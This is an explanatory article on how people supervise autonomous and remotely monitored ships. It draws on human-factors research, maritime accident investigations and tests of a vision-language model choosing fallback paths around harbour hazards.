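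Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention limits what it can achieve. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that it is necessary and has to restrict many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting for better evidence may mean taking detailed control of a few aircraft with almost no time left. Experience may not resolve this, since an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed. An alarm threshold does not resolve it either, because somebody still has to choose how early the alarm sounds.

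The participants had no time limit and discussed the problem as a group, so the study shows why the decision is difficult but not how often controllers would get it wrong. Someone supervising one ship can slow it down early, as with the divers, an option air traffic controllers lack. A traffic service or fleet operator faces a dilemma closer to the controllers', because stopping one ship in a narrow channel may create a problem for several others.

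### Warning earlier

Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine report growing difficulty instead of waiting to sound an alarm until it can no longer handle the situation. The supervisor can then ask what is wrong and make a small correction. An autonomous ship could report that its sensor readings are becoming less certain, or that a 30-degree turn will soon no longer be enough to avoid the ferry. The supervisor could then slow the ship and leave the steering to the automation.

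Such messages are less disruptive than alarms if they require no reply, but somebody has to be there to notice them, so the recommendation is hard to combine with a control room that is empty between alerts. Dekker and Woods also cite research showing that effective supervisors look for information and check how others are coping, which is a reason not to rely on alerts alone, even good ones.

### A fallback manoeuvre that buys time

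A ship can also give its supervisor time to catch up by slowing down or moving to a safer position. MUNIN's ships were supposed to stop if they lost contact with the centre. Porathe argues that the best action depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, the ship could continue for a while. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it might check for vessels coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then stop or anchor while broadcasting a warning.

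The Viking Sky incident shows why this choice must take the ship's situation into account. The generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, which is a sensible fallback for an engine but left the ship without propulsion near a rocky coast. It stopped about one ship's length from grounding. In Porathe's view, the crew should have been able to delay the shutdown, even at the risk of ruining the engines.

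### Choosing a fallback by meaning

Software that avoids collisions by calculating distances and courses may treat a diving flag as a small floating object. A person who recognises the flag knows divers may be nearby and keeps well clear. *Foundation models on the bridge*, published in December 2025, tests whether a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text, can make the same inference.

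In the system, called Semantic Lookout, a small, fast monitor is meant to raise an alert when the camera image differs from what the vessel has encountered before. Other software then finds the water in the image and draws up to 15 straight paths that stay on the water and keep a margin around obstacles. The vision-language model receives the image with the paths numbered. It returns a short description of the hazard, its implications and what to do, along with the number of one path. It can also select holding position, which is the default if the model fails to respond properly or there are no safe paths. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears, and the operator can override it by joystick at any time.

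This design limits the damage a poor answer can do because the model cannot invent a route or change the voyage plan, but it can still pick a path across open water that passes above a diver.

The researchers tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diving flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. Another language model compared each answer with a short description written by a person and scored it from 0 to 1. A version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.87, but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The extra 53 seconds improved the score by only 0.04, and a ship at 10 knots would have travelled about 270 metres in that time.

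Choosing a path was harder than describing the hazard. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choices (95% interval) | Among the raters' best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, majority of three answers | 68% (52–80%) | 48% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65%) | 13% |
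| Always hold position | 45% (31–60%) | 38% |

The model did better than the simple rules, but the intervals are wide, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. In about a third of the scenes, it also chose a path that the raters did not collectively accept.

In simulations based on the ten fire scenes, the model's choice increased the distance from the fire by an average of 3.5 metres after a minute. Keeping course reduced it by 4.3 metres, while holding position left it unchanged. Results for the model's choice ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Because the average gain is so small, holding position remains a strong alternative when the fire is not spreading and the vessel can keep still.

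The models performed worst on small, inconspicuous hazards. Nearly two-thirds of the answers about diving flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1.4% of those about fires. Some answers described a flag or a distant swimmer as a buoy but still recommended slowing down or keeping clear. A supervisor could easily accept that advice without realising that the model had missed the hazard. The comparison between hazards is imperfect because the flags and swimmers were real, while the researchers had added the fires and signs with image-editing software.

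They also ran the system five times on a small research ferry, with a diving flag as the hazard. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, which would have left only six of the 36 seconds in Porathe's sketch. Operators ashore then took control and brought the ferry to the dock. The operators wanted a permanent indication of who was in control, shorter text, and the hazard marked in the camera view so they would not have to look back and forth between the camera and the map.

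The tests covered one harbour and one forward camera, without night, glare or heavy spray, and the model made a single choice that it could not revise. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but the alert is a larger uncertainty. A person raised it by hand in all five runs on the water, and the researchers checked the automatic monitor only in a small separate test. The runs therefore show that a fallback manoeuvre can fill the time until an operator takes over, but not how often the automatic monitor would have detected the need for one.

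## Fourth approach: design awareness for the whole team

Even a timely alert to the right operator may not be enough, because the operator may need information that only an engineer, a crew member or the vessel traffic service has. In 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS, although the frigate's crew had radar and AIS. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) attributes the collision partly to a breakdown in communication. The bridge team and the traffic service had conflicting pictures of the traffic, and nobody reconciled them.

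Designers who take the fourth approach therefore begin with the people and machines involved, the information each needs, and the information that has to pass between them, rather than with one person's screen. An article in HindSight (2021), an air traffic safety magazine, applies the same reasoning to automation. It argues that in several recent aviation and road incidents the automation did not fail, but its designers had not fully considered what information it needed or what it needed to pass on to people.

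### Distributed and shared awareness

This approach is based on the theory of distributed situation awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, illustrate it with the example of a fire. A handheld gas analyser shows that the level of toxic gas has passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander has not seen the reading, and nobody has explained the danger, but the commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, realises that the crew is at risk and pulls everyone back.

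Stanton and his colleagues define distributed awareness as the knowledge active for a particular task within a system. They count the gas analyser as having some of this awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. Participants see the same scene differently because they have different goals, and one participant's awareness can make up for gaps in another's. Some of the communication is unspoken, like the pause in the doorway, so a newcomer may miss it.

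Shared awareness means that people have overlapping pictures of the situation, while distributed awareness requires only that their pictures be compatible. An operator guiding a ship past a ferry needs to know the clearance, and an engineer needs to know the engine temperatures. Showing both of them everything would add clutter and help neither. But each should know what information the other has, so that the engineer asks the operator how much room the ship has instead of guessing.

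Stanton and colleagues tried out the theory in a simulated operations room of a Type 23 frigate at a Royal Navy school. An observer listened to the radio exchanges through a crew member's console. The researchers also interviewed an expert about his decisions, picked out the items of knowledge he mentioned, and linked them in a network that showed which items mattered in each phase of a battle. Designers can use such a network to ask what would happen if they removed a link or moved a task to someone else.

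Some details of that room matter for ships monitored from shore. The crew sat side by side but talked mostly through headsets, with one open line connecting the captain, the warfare officers and the bridge. When something was unclear, they pointed at a screen, which people in different places cannot do without special equipment. The officer on the bridge could overrule a manoeuvring order from the operations room if he thought it dangerous. A crew aboard a remotely monitored ship might need the same authority.

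The network records the knowledge that the work requires, and the researchers deliberately left out differences between individuals. It therefore can't show whether a tired officer had that knowledge when he needed it.

### Endsley's reply

The dispute sharpened in 2015, when Salmon, Walker and Stanton argued in *Broken components versus broken systems* that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Endsley replied that year in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, attributing her critics' objections to misreadings of her model. She objected that if awareness belongs to the whole system, it seems enough for the necessary knowledge to exist somewhere in it. But if only an engineer knows that an engine will stop in five minutes, that knowledge does not help the operator who is steering into a channel.

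Defenders of the systems view reply that this objection misunderstands them, because a system's awareness depends on how its parts interact. On their account, a warning that never reaches the operator is a failure of the system. Endsley's model also covers teams and, like the systems view, does not require everyone to know everything. She defines team awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, and she expects people to share an understanding of the situation only where their responsibilities overlap.

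They would still build different centres. Following Endsley, a designer would do a goal-directed task analysis for each role and base that person's display on it. The operator's display would show the minutes left before the engine stops. The designer would test the displays with SAGAT, pausing a simulation to question each person separately.

A designer following Stanton would first map the messages between team members. The operator's display might show nothing about the engine, as long as the engineer's judgement reliably reached the operator in time. The designer would test this by tracing how information about a fault moves through the team, then removing a communication link and tracing it again.

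Endsley's design takes up more of the operator's screen and attention, but it still works when the engineer is busy or the line is down. The network exposes gaps that individual tests miss. For example, everyone in a centre could correctly answer every question about their own job even though nobody had told the traffic service that a ship was in trouble.

Both camps have also written more conciliatory work. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, a chapter Endsley co-wrote with Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, calls for integrating individual and team factors. *State-Of-Science* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) concludes that no single approach fits every problem and that researchers should match the model to the problem. For a remote centre, the choice can reasonably depend on how much time there is to act. Someone who has to act within a few minutes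 should have the facts on their own display, while for slower decisions it may be enough to know whom to ask.

### The people in and around a centre

Porathe, who was responsible for working out how many people a MUNIN centre would need, recalls a plan for about 100 ships. The plan had three control rooms, each with six operators and one supervisor. An operator would look after about six ships in open sea with little traffic, and fewer as traffic increased.

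The figure of six came from a routine that MUNIN called active monitoring. Each hour, the operator spent ten minutes "virtually onboard" each of six ships, checking its main readings. Eighteen operators could therefore cover 108 ships. Porathe has since said, jokingly, that he would now assign each operator five ships, to leave ten minutes an hour for coffee.

The weakness behind the joke is real, because the routine leaves no spare time. Suppose a fault on one ship takes up all of an operator's attention, and the other five operators divide that person's remaining ships. Each now has seven ships, and a round takes 70 minutes. If a second operator becomes fully occupied, four people have to cover 34 ships, and a round takes 85 minutes. The room supervisor has to notice who has time to spare, move the ships and make sure the operators taking them over learn what they need to know about them.

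Yemao Man, who led the trials of MUNIN's centre, later studied how such work is developing in practice. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, he and Anders Persson visited battery-powered and hybrid ferries, remote centres, a pilotage operator and a training academy, mainly in the Nordic countries. They observed the work and interviewed 44 people, of whom 27 had navigational backgrounds and 17 had engineering or other technical roles.

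One company expected two navigators and an engineer to supervise four to six ferries together. That is far more staff per ship than MUNIN planned, but ferries make 10 to 30 minute crossings, with frequent port calls and batteries to charge. At another centre, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet when a colleague is handling a critical event. Participants doubted that this would work with a larger fleet.

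Engineers ashore would lose early warnings such as the smell of burning insulation. Alarms were a poor substitute on one hybrid ferry, where engineers estimated that nearly half were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. So a crew member who can go and look at the machinery is a valuable source of information for an engineer ashore. But at one operation centre, engineers already spent a lot of time working out with the crew what was happening aboard.

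Man and Persson work for ABB, which supplies equipment for such ships. Some of what they report is people's expectations, because many of the centres are still under development. Even so, their account of engineering work fills a gap, because earlier research mostly studied navigation.

### An engine fault in a narrow channel

An invented example shows how the parts of this approach work together. An autonomous ship with two crew members aboard is heading for a harbour at 8 knots. It has 1 nautical mile of narrow channel left, which will take seven and a half minutes. The engine's cooling water begins to overheat, and at the present speed the automation will shut the engine down in five minutes. The ship would lose power a third of a nautical mile before the end of the channel.

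The engineer ashore knows that the engine could run for another 20 minutes under a lighter load. If the operator slows the ship to 5 knots at once, it will take 12 minutes to leave the channel, so the engine should last. But another ship is due to enter from the harbour end in nine minutes. Without the engine fault, the first ship would have been clear by then at 8 knots. At 5 knots, the two will meet inside the channel, so slowing down to protect the engine creates a problem for the traffic service.

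| Who | What they know | What they have to find out | How the message can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automation | The temperature and the shutdown limit | That stopping here is more dangerous than damaging the engine | The software has no means of accepting a delay |
| Operator | The ship's position and the room in the channel | How long the engine will last, and at what speed | The alarm gives a temperature but no time |
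| Engineer ashore | How the engine behaves under a lighter load | That the ship can't safely stop | The engineer's screens show machinery but no chart |
| Crew aboard | Any smoke, smell or noise, and whether the anchor is ready | The plan, and who is steering | The crew and the centre each assume that the other is steering |
| Traffic service | Another ship will enter in nine minutes | That the first ship will still be in the channel | The operator waits to call until the engine problem is solved |
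| Room supervisor | Which operators have time to spare | That somebody has to take over the operator's other ships | The operator is too busy to ask |

If the operator spends one of the five minutes before the shutdown reaching the engineer and two explaining the situation, only two remain. MUNIN's trials had the same problem when operators called in a captain who had not been following events. A centre could save most of those three minutes by sending the alarm to the operator and the engineer together, with the chart and the engine readings on both screens.

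An open voice line like the frigate's would let the crew and the room supervisor hear the plan without separate calls. It could also become crowded, since one room might handle 36 ships. The frigate's crew usually kept the air battle on a different radio net from the surface and underwater battles, and a centre could open a separate line for each incident. The traffic service should be on that line from the beginning. In this example, it could ask the other ship to wait, but only if someone calls the service before that ship enters the channel.

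### Hand-overs

Control may have to pass between the ship and the centre during such an event. Man and Persson found that the rules for this were "largely undefined". One company planned to leave authority with captains at first and gradually give the centre more to do, but it had not settled how to transfer control at each stage. Some navigators thought people aboard should keep control of manoeuvring for now. Some engineers at remote centres wanted the centre to have control from the start and pass it to the ship only when necessary. Participants feared the uncertainty would cause hesitation or conflicting actions in an emergency.

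A badly designed hand-over can leave two people steering, or nobody. To avoid leaving nobody in control, a hand-over between a crew and a centre could follow the same principle as Porathe's joystick button. The side in control would keep it until the other side accepted, and both displays would then change together. The designers would also have to decide in advance who has control if the link fails halfway. Man and Persson saw a centre lose its connection during one of their visits.

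The engineer and the traffic service also need to know about the change, or they will call the wrong person. The ship's automation needs to receive this information too. Participants described automated systems that changed mode without an alarm during a critical approach, so the crew could only react afterwards.

At a change of shift, control stays in the centre, but the outgoing operator leaves with knowledge that the displays don't record. That might include an agreement with a pilot, a reply the operator is still waiting for, or an alarm that has come back five times and cleared each time. The new operator has to learn this for six ships at once. A written log for each ship would help, and so would asking the new operator to repeat the important points back. The centre could also stagger its shifts, replacing its six operators one at a time rather than all together, so that five people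 who watched the previous hours are still there to answer questions.

### What researchers have studied

Research on autonomous ships often uses "team" to mean one operator and one machine. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, uses the word this way and leaves out the decisions of other crew. The thesis mainly concerns medium-sized uncrewed vessels that do work such as surveys in British coastal waters.

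Lynch reviewed earlier research and identified seven factors that affect decisions: decision support, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks, accountability and situation awareness. She then applied them to the crash of a Watchkeeper military drone, comparing what its operators did with what should have happened. The comparison showed that clearly defined roles matter, as well as training and interface design. Interviews with seven operators of autonomous ships and four experts produced principles for design and training, such as giving operators several sources of information that they can check against one another.

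She also analysed the individual steps of a remotely supervised survey. Most were checks, and few commands were needed when all went well. She found many possible errors, most of them unlikely. Her remedies included more noticeable alerts and prompts to make particular checks.

The part of the thesis closest to team design is a list of behaviours for assessing how well an operator and a machine work together. Lynch drew on research into human teams and arrived at nine categories:

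- closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms a message and the sender checks that it was understood
- decision-making
- leadership
- monitoring each other's performance
- backing each other up
- adaptability
- situation awareness
- shared mental models
- trust

With closed-loop communication, the ship in the channel would confirm the order for 5 knots and then show that its speed was falling. Backing up the operator is harder for a machine, since it would have to detect that the operator was overloaded. Lynch leaves open how designers could build such behaviour into future ships.

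Josten also reviewed research on larger teams. He searched three databases, found 162 records and included 51 publications from 2010 to 2025, many of which fell under more than one theme. Of the 51, 32 dealt with situation awareness and how to measure or model it, and 31 with how teams think, learn and train. Only 19 dealt with maritime operations and distributed cognition, 12 with teams of people and machines, and 11 with displays.

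The studies measured quite different things. Some used SAGAT or similar questions, while others analysed what people said, compared their mental models, or mapped the flow of information as Stanton's group had done. Josten found that no single method covered all of team cognition, and warned against treating frequent communication as evidence of awareness. A message counts as evidence only if it contains something relevant to the task, someone uses it, and it changes what the team understands or plans.

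In one study of submarine control rooms, the crew talked less but completed more tasks when they sat in a circle facing inwards, which shows why the warning matters. In a nuclear control room study, pairs of operators had better shared awareness when they could point at and mark a common display. Such a display might partly replace the frigate crew's habit of pointing at a screen. Teams that included a software agent coordinated less well than all-human teams when something unexpected happened, because the software did not anticipate its teammates' needs.

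These results give designers ideas to try, but they come from other fields, such as submarines, aviation and nuclear power, which Josten includes because there is little research on remote ships. He screened and coded the publications himself, discussing doubtful cases with colleagues, and could not obtain 16 reports that he wanted to assess.

He identifies three gaps in the research. Researchers have yet to test the network methods over long periods in working remote centres. They also need to find out whether debriefings, training in one another's jobs or automation that adapts to workload help maritime teams of people and machines. Finally, they need to compare remote teams with ordinary bridge crews. Without that comparison, a designer can't tell which misunderstandings come from working at a distance and which would happen on any bridge, as they did aboard the Helge Ingstad.

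## Can a person watching reliable automation notice when it goes wrong?

Crews on ordinary bridges have also failed to notice that their automation had gone wrong, even though they could see the sea around them. The first approach depends on a supervisor at a desk doing better than those crews, because continuous watching is useful only if the watcher notices the fault. The third approach assumes that supervisors will often miss faults, and uses software to detect them.

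*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that industrial plant operators face "an impossible task" when engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, then ask the person to check the computer. The operator can't verify decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and that judgment is a poor standard if the firm bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate. A ship's supervisor can see that the planned track bends to starboard, but can't repeat the comparison of routes that the software makes every few seconds.

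### Why supervisors miss faults

A supervisor can fall out of the loop in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Attention drifts when people watch a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watching attentively for only about half an hour. She cited Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a pointer on a dial for an occasional double jump. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults at all, which goes further than his results. His volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most of them. A supervisor who did as well would still be a weak last defence, because some faults would go unnoticed.

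*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) connects this loss of vigilance with mind wandering, in which people think about something unrelated to the task. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) distinguishes the two by eye movements. Giving supervisors something to do does not guarantee that they pay attention. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

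Misplaced reliance on automation, often called complacency, can affect a supervisor who is wide awake. Suppose a ship's software makes one serious navigational error in 2,000 hours, and the supervisor compares its chart position with the radar every ten minutes. With 12,000 comparisons for each error, skipping one is almost always harmless, so the supervisor comes to believe that the comparisons are unnecessary. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people aboard. The crew had not set the flaps correctly for take-off and relied on a warning system that failed to sound.

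Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept correcting with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. A ship's autopilot can similarly hold a steady heading by applying more and more rudder. The heading display would look normal, so the supervisor would also need to see how the rudder angle had changed over the past hour.

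Bainbridge's account shows that loss of skill affects operators' ability to detect faults, as well as their more commonly discussed ability to recover from them. An experienced plant operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while someone out of practice overcorrects and then has to wait to see the result. If the plant behaves oddly, the unpractised operator can't tell whether it has a fault or whether their own adjustment was wrong. Operators also need time to rebuild their picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She suspected that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would lack. Remote centres that now employ master mariners may face the same problem a generation later.

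An alert, skilled person can still be wrong about what the automation is set to do, an error called mode confusion. SA Technologies gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have ordered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down almost four times as fast as they intended. Better vigilance helps only to a limited extent, because a person who is mistaken about the mode will tend to interpret each new reading to fit that belief.

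### What experiments show as automation increases

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested whether people lose awareness simply because they stop making the decisions. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends choices from stored rules. Their control ranged from making every decision alone to leaving everything to the system. The experimenters then made the system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it.

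People with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the loss was smaller when they had kept more control. Participants under automation still perceived the relevant information (level 1) but understood it less well (level 2). Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. If they were right, a brighter or fuller display would not restore the supervisor's understanding.

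Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate moving boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to generate strategies, possibly because considering its suggestions was extra work. In the trials with failures, the automation handed back control three times in ten minutes. People who expect a failure every few minutes stay ready for one, so the experiment is weak evidence about a supervisor whose ship has run well for a month.

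A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such studies found that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, whose group did the meta-analysis, call this the "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated, then compared that order with the order of their results. The measure, Kendall's tau (τ), is +1 if the two orders match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

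| Measure | Experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Endsley and Kiris's experiment showed one of the clearest declines, with a τ of −0.84 for both awareness and recovery. Their participants' reported workload did not change with automation, so they lost awareness without feeling that the job had become easier. Because τ compares only rank orders, the τ values measure how consistently one thing rose or fell with another, not how many faults people missed.

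The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that extended automation from analysing information to choosing an action. On a ship, this is the difference between software that only warns of a close approach to the ferry and software that also picks the turn. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but the −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

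One practical lesson would be to let the supervisor choose between manoeuvres, but someone responsible for six ships may not have the time or attention to do so. It can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators did worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Whether the results apply to professionals

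Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubt that the meta-analysis reveals much about complex work. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They also object to ranking real systems by their amount of automation. Several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their rules for pilots, then dropped them because pilots combine functions in ways that don't form a single scale. A ship that steers automatically while an engineer manages its engine by hand is also hard to place on such a scale.

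The two researchers then tested the idea on professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The procedure software had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Awareness rose with automation, contrary to the meta-analysis's prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

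Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself is wrong or stops working, but in the simulator a plant valve failed to close while the software went on working. More automation of fault management could well help crews to manage a plant fault like this.

They also argued that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, and a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

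The objection about the valve is the most important one for ships. A highly automated ship may be easier to supervise when a cooling pump fails and the software diagnoses the fault correctly, but the nuclear study gives no reason to think the same is true when the software has mistaken a ferry for a buoy. Still, the reply shows only that the study did not test this properly, not that experienced supervisors would do as badly as students. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open for real work.

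In a ship simulator in Norway, seven second-year deck officers each supervised eight encounters based on real traffic around a ferry crossing. The system alerted the officer to a difficult situation and showed its planned manoeuvre on a chart. The officer then had one or two minutes before the manoeuvre began. Independent experts had judged that the officer should intervene in half of the encounters and leave the ship alone in the rest.

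The officers did well in simple encounters, but their judgment varied widely in complex ones. All seven intervened in one encounter that required it, but five also took over in another that did not. One officer intervened in seven of the eight encounters and another in only two. The trial shows that people can disagree about whether a plan is bad even when an alert prompts them to check it. The numbers are small, however, and because of the alert, the officers did not have to notice the problem themselves. Half the encounters also involved a bad plan, which gave the officers far more reason to be suspicious than a supervisor of reliable automation would have.

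### The Royal Majesty: a lost satellite position

Two ship accidents provide evidence that the experiments can't, because the people involved did not know a failure was coming. Both ships had full crews aboard, and neither was autonomous or remotely controlled, so the accidents are evidence about people supervising automation at sea. A supervisor ashore would have had different cues.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed without correcting for drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions. About 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off its planned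 track. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured.

The receiver sounded only a brief alarm when it lost the signal and then displayed the letters "DR" in small type for the rest of the voyage. The officers regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the same receiver, so the ship always appeared to be on track. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working on the bridge and would have given a different position. The officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and since they did not know the GPS had failed, they did not compare the two.

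Later cues should have made the officers doubt their position. The chief officer saw a radar echo about where he expected the first buoy of the approach to Boston, but it came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. Lookouts then reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit where the officers thought the ship was. The officers accepted the evidence that agreed with the chart and gave too little weight to the rest.

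A large, lasting warning that the satellite position was gone, or a comparison with Loran-C, could have exposed the fault on the first day. The ship drifted 17 miles in 34 hours, an average of half a knot. That is too slow to notice on a display, but if the drift was steady, the displayed position and the Loran-C position would have been a mile apart after about two hours. The master asked about the buoy and received a false answer. An additional officer would have helped only if that person's job was to compare independent sources.

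A modern shore centre might not have done better. Ships usually broadcast their GPS position on AIS, so the shore chart could have repeated the error. Shore radar would have shown the ship's real position, but only if it was in range.

### HMNZS Manawanui: the wrong explanation for a ship that would not turn

HMNZS Manawanui, a survey and diving ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, was surveying a reef off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024. The crew tried to change course, but the ship did not respond and kept heading towards land. It ran aground on the reef and sank the next day. All 75 people aboard survived.

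The crew believed that the ship's thruster controls had failed, but the Navy's Court of Inquiry found that the autopilot was still engaged. The crew knew where they were, could see the reef, and had noticed at once that something was wrong. Their failure was at level 2 of situation awareness, because they misunderstood the cause. The Royal Majesty's officers, by contrast, lacked correct information about their position from the start.

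The unresponsive controls were a cue, but a thruster failure and an engaged autopilot can look alike to the person at the controls. The mode setting would have distinguished them. The standard response to a suspected thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control, but they did not check in time. The inquiry also criticised the crew's training and the planning of the survey, so the missed check was only part of the explanation.

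A second position source would not have helped, because nobody was mistaken about the position. A display could have helped by showing the steering mode where the crew were already looking. For instance, the message "Autopilot has control" could appear beside the steering control when someone moves it while the autopilot is engaged. Having one person read the emergency checklist aloud while another handled the ship could also have helped, because the check would not have depended on the person who had already settled on an explanation. Someone in a remote operations centre could read the checklist if the centre received the ship's steering mode directly from the steering system and had an open line to the bridge.

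### Software that checks stated limits

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must do the basic monitoring for rare faults. One way to build such an alarm is runtime monitoring, in which separate software checks a system's behaviour against stated limits while the system operates. BOAUT excluded silent deviations from its study and relied on automated monitoring to catch them.

Engineers first have to turn a requirement into something a computer can measure. "Know where the ship is" is too vague. A usable version is that two independent position sources, p₁ and p₂, must never differ by more than a distance d:

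|p₁(t) − p₂(t)| ≤ d.

If one position source drifts away from the other at a steady speed v, the monitor raises an alert after a time d/v, where d is the largest separation it allows. With a limit of one nautical mile and the Royal Majesty's average drift of half a knot, the alert would come after two hours. Unlike an officer, the software makes this comparison the same way throughout the voyage.

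A monitor can also catch a failure to act if someone has worked out a deadline for acting. In the earlier encounter with the ferry at equal speeds, a 30-degree turn had to begin at least 1.37 miles before the crossing point to leave half a mile of clearance. The monitor could alert the supervisor if the ship is 2 miles from the crossing point, has not begun to turn, and has a predicted clearance below half a mile. At 10 knots, the supervisor would then have just under four minutes before the 30-degree turn became too late. The table gives illustrative limits for the same ship.

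| Stated limit | What a breach can reveal | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent positions agree within 0.2 miles | A receiver that has lost its satellites | An outdated chart, because both positions are correct |
| The ship stays within 0.25 miles of its planned track | A steering fault or an unreported detour | A planned track that crosses a diving site |
| Predicted clearance from every tracked vessel is at least half a mile | A turn that is too small or too late | A kayak that the sensors have not detected |
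| The heading starts to change within 20 seconds of an order | An autopilot that is still holding the old course | A correct response to a mistaken order |

The most important property of a monitor is its independence from the system it checks. The Royal Majesty's navigation system had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning. When the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. A monitor for a ship's tracking software likewise needs its own source of data, such as raw radar echoes or AIS reports.

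Limits also have to suit the situation. A limit of 0.25 miles from the planned track may be sensible at sea but far too loose in a channel 200 metres wide. Tightening every limit would cause more false alerts. And a monitor can't flag behaviour that nobody thought to set a limit for, such as passing close to a diving flag while staying on track and clear of every detected vessel.

The monitor can fail as well, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when it did. Software can detect some of these failures by sending a regular test signal and raising an alert if no reply arrives. A centre could also feed the monitor a false position at the start of each watch to check that it responds. The supervisor should know about this test in advance, since Bainbridge warned that staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in the system. The test covers only the faults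 its designers chose to imitate.

Short scheduled checks are a more realistic task for a person than hours of watching. Every 20 minutes, for example, the supervisor could compare a radar bearing to a headland with the chart, and check that the control mode is the one the crew believes is active. Each comparison has to use a source that the automation did not supply, or the supervisor will repeat the mistake of the Royal Majesty's crew, who carefully plotted positions that were wrong from the first day.

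## Does showing the automation's reasoning help supervisors catch its errors?

So far, experiments support other benefits of showing a ship's reasoning better than they support the claim that it helps supervisors catch bad manoeuvres. A supervisor can detect a wrong position by comparing a radar bearing with the chart, but this check doesn't help when the position is right and the automation selects a bad manoeuvre. Advocates of transparency expect supervisors to catch such errors more often if the display also shows the reasons for the manoeuvre.

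### Understanding, agreeing and catching errors

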